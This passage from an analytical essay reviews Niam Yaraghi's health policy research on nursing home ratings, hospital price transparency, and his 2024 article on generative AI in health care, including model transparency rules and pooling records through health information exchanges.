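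CMS had begun changing the system before these papers came out. Starting in late 2014, it announced more targeted inspections, extra quality measures and the use of payroll data. Since 2018 it has based staffing stars on payroll records, which auditors can check against the wages a home paid. In 2023 it began auditing whether homes had wrongly recorded residents as having schizophrenia. That diagnosis removes residents from a quality measure on antipsychotic drugs, and homes found to have recorded it wrongly can lose stars. These changes address part of the problem Han and colleagues described, but homes still supply much of the quality data themselves.

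### Hospital prices

Since January 2021, a federal rule has required US hospitals to publish their prices in a form that software can read. Yaraghi and Xiru Pan, a doctoral student at Miami, studied the rule's effects in *From Hidden Fees to Open Books*, a 2025 paper in the journal *Production and Operations Management*. Using data on hospital stays in Florida, where hospitals began to comply at different times, they compared changes at hospitals that had published their prices with changes at those that had not.

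At hospitals that complied, charges fell for self-paying patients having elective procedures. The Incidental Economist's *The Promise and Problems of Hospital Price Transparency* puts the fall at nearly 25 percent for elective services and 12 percent for self-paying patients overall. These patients also became more likely to choose hospitals that had published their prices. Yaraghi and Pan (2025), in *The hospital price transparency rule is working, but patients still need help*, report no similar change for insured or emergency patients.

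Part of the saving came from lower prices and part from less care. Yaraghi and Pan found that patients had shorter stays and treatment that used fewer resources. They interpret this as hospitals responding to cost-conscious patients. Some of the care that was cut may well have been unnecessary, but length of stay doesn't measure how well patients recovered, so the cuts could also have lowered the quality of care.

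Another reason for caution is that hospitals chose when to comply. A hospital that already planned to compete for self-paying patients had more reason to publish its prices early and might have cut its charges anyway. Still, the results are consistent with the rule having caused the fall, since the effect appears only among patients who could shop around. People in an emergency rarely have time to compare hospitals, and *Trends in Hospital Pricing for Vulnerable Emergency Department Users, 2021-2023* found that emergency department prices for self-paying patients rose significantly over those years.

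Insured patients may still benefit from published prices they never look at, because insurers can use a competitor's published rate in negotiations. TechTarget's *Hospital price transparency cuts costs, but limitations signal more work* describes a study of 89 cancer services at 228 hospitals, which found that the prices negotiated with commercial insurers fell. Turquoise Health, one of the organisations behind the study, runs a price transparency platform and so has an interest in the result.

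Yaraghi and Pan want stricter enforcement and tools that show price and quality side by side. They wrote in 2025 that only 34.5 percent of hospitals complied, but estimates vary widely by source. RSM (2026), a consultancy, cites a CMS figure of roughly 75 percent and strict audits by advocacy groups that found 20 to 30 percent. Better tools would not help everyone. The Incidental Economist notes that in 2022 nearly half of metropolitan areas had only one or two hospital systems providing inpatient care. It suggests that the savings in Florida may be close to the most that publishing prices can achieve.

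### When disclosure and liability change behaviour

Disclosure seems to work when people can use the information to take their business elsewhere. Self-paying patients in Florida could do so, and hospitals responded to them. Families choosing a nursing home could too. Han and colleagues cite research in which one-star homes lost 8 percent of their market share after the ratings came out, while five-star homes gained more than 6 percent. But that pressure also made misleading reports more profitable, so ratings need more checking when they influence customers' choices.

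Patients have no such influence over a hospital's billing contractor, and most do not know who it is. The pressure has to come from liability instead, which works only if the contractor expects a penalty. Ignatovski points out that the Omnibus rules left most security measures to each organisation and that direct enforcement against business associates has been limited. Yaraghi's 2016 proposals for certification and insurance audits might do more, because under both, someone would inspect a contractor's security before it lost any data.

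## The 2024 article on generative AI in health care

On January 8, 2024, Brookings republished *Generative AI in health care*, an article that had first appeared in the journal Health Affairs. Giving Compass, a website for charitable donors, names Yaraghi as the author. He advises doctors and hospitals to start by using AI for repetitive tasks in which a mistake does little harm. He also warns that AI could strengthen large hospital systems, which hold the most patient data, and proposes that HIEs pool records and offer AI to all their members.

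The article is a commentary with no original data. Yaraghi's September 2025 CV lists no research on AI in health care, so the article is the best source for his views on the subject, but only as they stood in January 2024.

### How he came to the subject

Yaraghi does not explain in the article what drew him to AI, but its section on HIEs builds on his earlier research, and his CV lists related work. He taught a course on machine learning in Python in spring 2022 and again in 2023. In 2022, he and D. Porreca wrote a report on population health analytics in primary care for the Milbank Memorial Fund, a health policy foundation. Such analytics use data on a whole group of patients to find those who need attention, which is one of the uses of AI he discusses in the article.

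According to his CV, Yaraghi was also a guest editor of a 2024 special issue of the journal MIS Quarterly on AI and information assurance (keeping data secure and reliable), and he created an online graduate course, AI for Business, for spring 2025. This work shows that his interest in AI continued, but it came too late to explain how that interest began.

Yaraghi lists a 2023 federal document as citing his research, a proposed rule on "Certification Program Updates, Algorithm Transparency, and Information Sharing" published in the Federal Register on April 18. The citation probably concerned the exchange of records rather than algorithms, because much of the proposal deals with information blocking, on which Yaraghi had written for years, and he lists no study of medical algorithms.

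### The test: repetitive and low-risk

Yaraghi holds that generative AI works best on highly repetitive, low-risk tasks. Repetition matters because a model learns patterns from past data, and its output depends on the future resembling them. When the risk is low, patients and staff can learn what the system does well, and developers can correct its faults, before anyone relies on it for something serious.

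*The Potential and Perils of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Quality Improvement* (2024), published by others six months later, similarly predicts that the first uses will be narrow, low-risk ones that automate routine work, and that AI for whole clinical decisions will need more research.

The test combines two conditions that often conflict. Checking prescriptions for dangerous combinations, for example, is very repetitive, but a mistake can kill someone. Yaraghi gives no rule for such cases, even though they include some of the uses he favours.

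His hope that easy tasks will build trust also depends on what people expect. Brookings' commentary *Why and how should we regulate the use of AI* (2024) describes simulations in which a modestly accurate AI tool made a population less healthy. The tool's advice was helpful on average but fell short of what users expected. Disappointed users lost trust, told their friends, and became less likely to seek treatment or follow advice. The populations were hypothetical, so the result shows only that this could happen, but it suggests that a hospital should avoid overselling even a low-risk tool.

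### Taking a history

Yaraghi is most confident about using AI to collect medical histories. An AI system could question patients in plain language and summarise their answers for the doctor. If it could also retrieve their records from an HIE, it could ask better questions. For example, if a patient's record lists a blood thinner and the patient mentions taking ibuprofen, the system could ask whether they are still taking the blood thinner and warn the doctor about the risk of bleeding.

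Yaraghi considers this work fairly low-risk, which is true only if the doctor checks the result. A summary that leaves out a patient's blood thinner could lead to a harmful prescription.

Consumer chatbots now do part of this job without an HIE. In January 2026 OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records and ask questions about them. Yaraghi had expected the provider's system to fetch the record, but with these products the patient supplies it. A hospital's reluctance to share records with its competitors therefore matters less.

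### Diagnosis

Yaraghi thought it premature to rely on general-purpose models for diagnosis. He wrote that systems such as ChatGPT had learned only from publicly available data and lacked the medical histories held in electronic records. (OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 also mentions licensed data, so "only" was too strong.) He expected rare diseases to be especially hard because there are few cases to learn from. He wanted AI to assist physicians, not replace them, even after it had been trained on large medical datasets.

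Later results count against his claim about data. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Microsoft researchers tested AI on 304 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine. The system started with a short description of the patient and had to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. A general-purpose OpenAI model, run with software that organised its reasoning, reached the right diagnosis in up to 85.5 percent of cases, compared with an average of 20 percent for practising doctors.

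The comparison was unfair to the doctors, who could not consult colleagues or reference works as they normally would. The cases were also unusual ones that someone had already solved and written up, whereas a family doctor sees many people with vague symptoms and nothing seriously wrong. But a general-purpose model did well on the kind of rare disease that Yaraghi expected it to get wrong. Access to a patient's own record still matters, because a model cannot use an old scan it has not been given. That is a reason to let AI read a patient's record when diagnosing that patient, but it is not an argument for training AI on millions of records.

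### Treatment

Yaraghi thought AI was unlikely to be used in treatment in the near future. Providers are held responsible for their treatments in malpractice cases, and he doubted that the law would shift this responsibility to developers or that developers would accept it. He also thought that patients did not yet trust AI enough, and that it could not match physicians beyond "simple medication management".

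That exception covers the first of Utah's two AI prescribing pilots, in which a company's AI renews prescriptions for nearly 200 common medications for chronic conditions. The second lets an AI from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, Becker's Hospital Review reported in October 2026. The AI chooses from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions for the next 400 after they are made, and then checks a weekly sample.

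Yaraghi's forecast was too cautious, but his test holds up fairly well. Acne is common, the permitted drugs are relatively safe, and supervision loosens only as experience grows, much as he recommended. His argument about liability looks weaker. Doctronic, the company behind the renewals, said it had obtained malpractice insurance covering its AI, so at least one developer was willing to take on some of the risk. The pilots are small and involve simple drugs, so they provide little evidence about whether AI could manage treatments such as chemotherapy.

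### Monitoring and population health

After treatment, doctors have few ways of knowing whether patients follow their advice. Yaraghi saw considerable promise in using AI to analyse data from phones and wearable devices, advise patients, and alert the provider when a patient's health worsens. This use does not fit his test well because, although monitoring is repetitive, missing a warning about a failing heart is a serious error. If the system sends too many alerts in order to avoid missing a warning, nurses may start to ignore them.

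For population health, he proposed using AI to predict which patients are likely to return to hospital and having people design a care plan for each. He warned that current models perform poorly because medical records contain little about patients' social circumstances and daily lives, and suggested adding data from wearables. That could introduce a new bias. If poorer and older patients are less likely to own a smartwatch, the model will have the least data on many of the patients at highest risk of returning.

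A system that estimates a patient's chance of readmission is predictive AI, which is older than the generative AI in the article's title. Hospitals have used predictive AI for years with mixed results. A model that works in one hospital may fail in another, even on a repetitive task such as screening for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The 2023 federal proposal describes a model that cut in-hospital sepsis deaths by 39.5 percent in one trial but performed much worse in a separate evaluation. Another widely adopted sepsis model detected only 33 percent of cases when outside researchers tested it.

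### Transparency and the federal rule

The first of Yaraghi's three proposals is that AI developers be open about their systems and work with health professionals, so that errors from faulty data or biased algorithms are found. He does not specify what developers should disclose or who should check it.

A federal rule had just addressed the first question. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health IT (ONC) proposed to extend its existing requirements for decision-support software to AI and other predictive models, as its *Increasing the Transparency and Trustworthiness of AI in Health Care* explains. According to Hooper Lundy's *Key Takeaways for Health Care Providers regarding new AI Transparency Provisions*, ONC released the final version on December 13, 2023. Yaraghi's article, which Brookings published less than four weeks later, does not mention the rule.

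Under the rule, developers of certified record software give users standard information, often called a model card, about the predictive models they supply, including each model's intended use. In its proposal, ONC argued that developers knew far more than hospitals about how well their models worked, so hospitals could not tell good products from bad ones and good developers went unrewarded. ONC decided against minimum performance standards, which it thought would be a heavier burden in a field that was still changing.

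ONC put the cost to developers at between $82 million and $335 million over ten years. Its main estimate of the benefits, from better prediction of sepsis and avoidable hospital stays, was about $1.04 billion. That figure depends on two guesses: that disclosure would raise the share of cases that models detect by five percentage points, and that use of the better models would grow by two percentage points a year. With other plausible values, ONC's estimate ranged from $260 million to $3.1 billion.

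In December 2025 the same office proposed to drop the model card requirement as part of a wider cut to its certification rules. Yaraghi's earlier work supports arguments on both sides, though he has not made the connection himself. His study of hospital prices suggests that disclosure can work when buyers use it. But model cards, like the nursing home ratings, rely on self-reported information. Repeal would do little harm if few hospitals read the cards and nobody checks them, but if hospitals use them to choose products, auditing the cards would be better than abolishing them.

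### Informed consent

Second, Yaraghi proposed that providers tell patients what part AI plays in their care and what privacy they give up by agreeing to its use. He was particularly concerned about data from wearables and other devices, which reveal more about daily life than a medical record does.

Yaraghi's proposal works best when a provider chooses the tool, because the provider has a duty to the patient and HIPAA governs what it does with the data. When patients connect their own records to a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally does not protect that copy. Their privacy then depends on the company's long terms, whether they read them, and other consumer and state privacy laws. A doctor's explanation would not help someone who uses the chatbot at home, so the proposal leaves out a large part of how patients now use medical AI.

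### Sharing AI through HIEs

Yaraghi's third and most distinctive proposal is for HIEs to combine the records of many providers for training AI, and then offer the resulting tools to every member as a shared service. Otherwise, he argues, large health systems could use their larger stores of data to build better AI, which would strengthen their market position and eventually raise costs. Small independent providers and the communities they serve would fall behind.

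A family practice with 4,000 patients could use such a service to decide whom to call after a hospital stay. If 200 of its patients leave hospital each year and 30 of them are readmitted within a month, those 30 cases are far too few to train a reliable model. An HIE covering 800,000 similar people could train one on 40,000 discharges and 6,000 readmissions, then send the practice a risk score for each patient as they go home. Generative AI could add a short summary of the hospital stay.

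If the practice's nurse has time to call 50 of the 200 patients and picks them at random, she will reach seven or eight of the 30 who would otherwise return. If the 50 patients with the highest scores include half of those who would return, she will reach 15. If one in five calls to patients who would otherwise return prevents a return, the practice avoids three hospital stays a year instead of one or two. The gain is modest, and it depends on the nurse as much as on the model. The practice would pay the nurse's wages, but most of the money saved would go to the insurer.

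Some evidence suggests that smaller providers are at a disadvantage, though not always because of data. In *Will AI Widen or Close the Disparity Gap*, Amirfar (2025) writes as an administrator at an independent safety-net hospital in Brooklyn, which serves patients regardless of their ability to pay. He has seen electronic records, diagnostic technology and telemedicine reach such hospitals late, and fears that AI will too, particularly as insurers use it to deny claims while poorer hospitals cannot afford comparable tools. The obstacle he describes is money, though his account is only one person's experience.

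In a national survey, *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (2025), Nong and colleagues found that 65 percent of hospitals used predictive models in 2023, and that 79 percent of those got models from the company that supplied their EHR software. A small hospital can therefore obtain AI without much data of its own. But hospitals with high profit margins and those in larger systems were more likely to test the models on their own patients, so smaller hospitals may be using much the same products with less idea of whether they work.

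### Objections to the HIE proposal

Large health systems have little reason to share records with a health information exchange (HIE). Yaraghi argued in 2015 that hospitals withhold records because sharing helps their competitors. If his fear of data monopolies is justified, records are now worth even more to the hospitals that hold them, and pooling them would give away that advantage. He wanted providers to be able to charge for sharing in 2015. In the 2024 article, he calls on industry leaders, regulators and health care consortia to widen access to data, but he doesn't propose paying providers to share or requiring them to. Without payment or a requirement, an HIE might train its models mostly on records from small providers.

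Consent is another problem. Most patients in his Western New York study agreed to let other providers see their records, but some might object to someone using the same data to build a product. HIPAA lets providers use records for treatment and for their own operations without asking each patient, but whether this covers training a model depends on who trains it and for what purpose. An HIE could first remove details that identify patients. That is difficult with doctors' notes, where a mention of an unusual job or accident may reveal who someone is. Yaraghi does not discuss whether patients could keep their data out of training and still benefit from the AI.

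Pooling records for AI also creates a larger target for hackers, as Yaraghi's work on data breaches would suggest. One partial solution is federated learning, in which each hospital keeps its records and trains a model on them, and only the results are combined. This reduces the need for a central store, but every hospital needs suitable computers and data in the same format, and a trained model can still leak information about individuals.

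HIEs may also lack the means to do the job. They would have to hire AI engineers, pay for computing, monitor the models for errors and settle who is liable when one fails. The National Academies' *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Health and Medicine* lists infrastructure limitations among the main risks of using generative AI in health care. EHR companies already have the engineers and supply the models to most hospitals that use predictive models, so an HIE would have to offer something they do not. An HIE would also become a powerful holder of data, and its members would need some control over its prices and over who else could use the models. Yaraghi advises some HIEs, and his proposal would give them a new product.

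HIEs might be better suited to a more modest service, testing commercial models on their region's records and telling members which ones work for local patients. This would be useful because the models' performance varies so much from place to place. An HIE would not need to build anything, and a small hospital that cannot afford its own evaluation would get one. Large systems would also have less to lose, because the HIE would use their records to check a model rather than help a rival build one.
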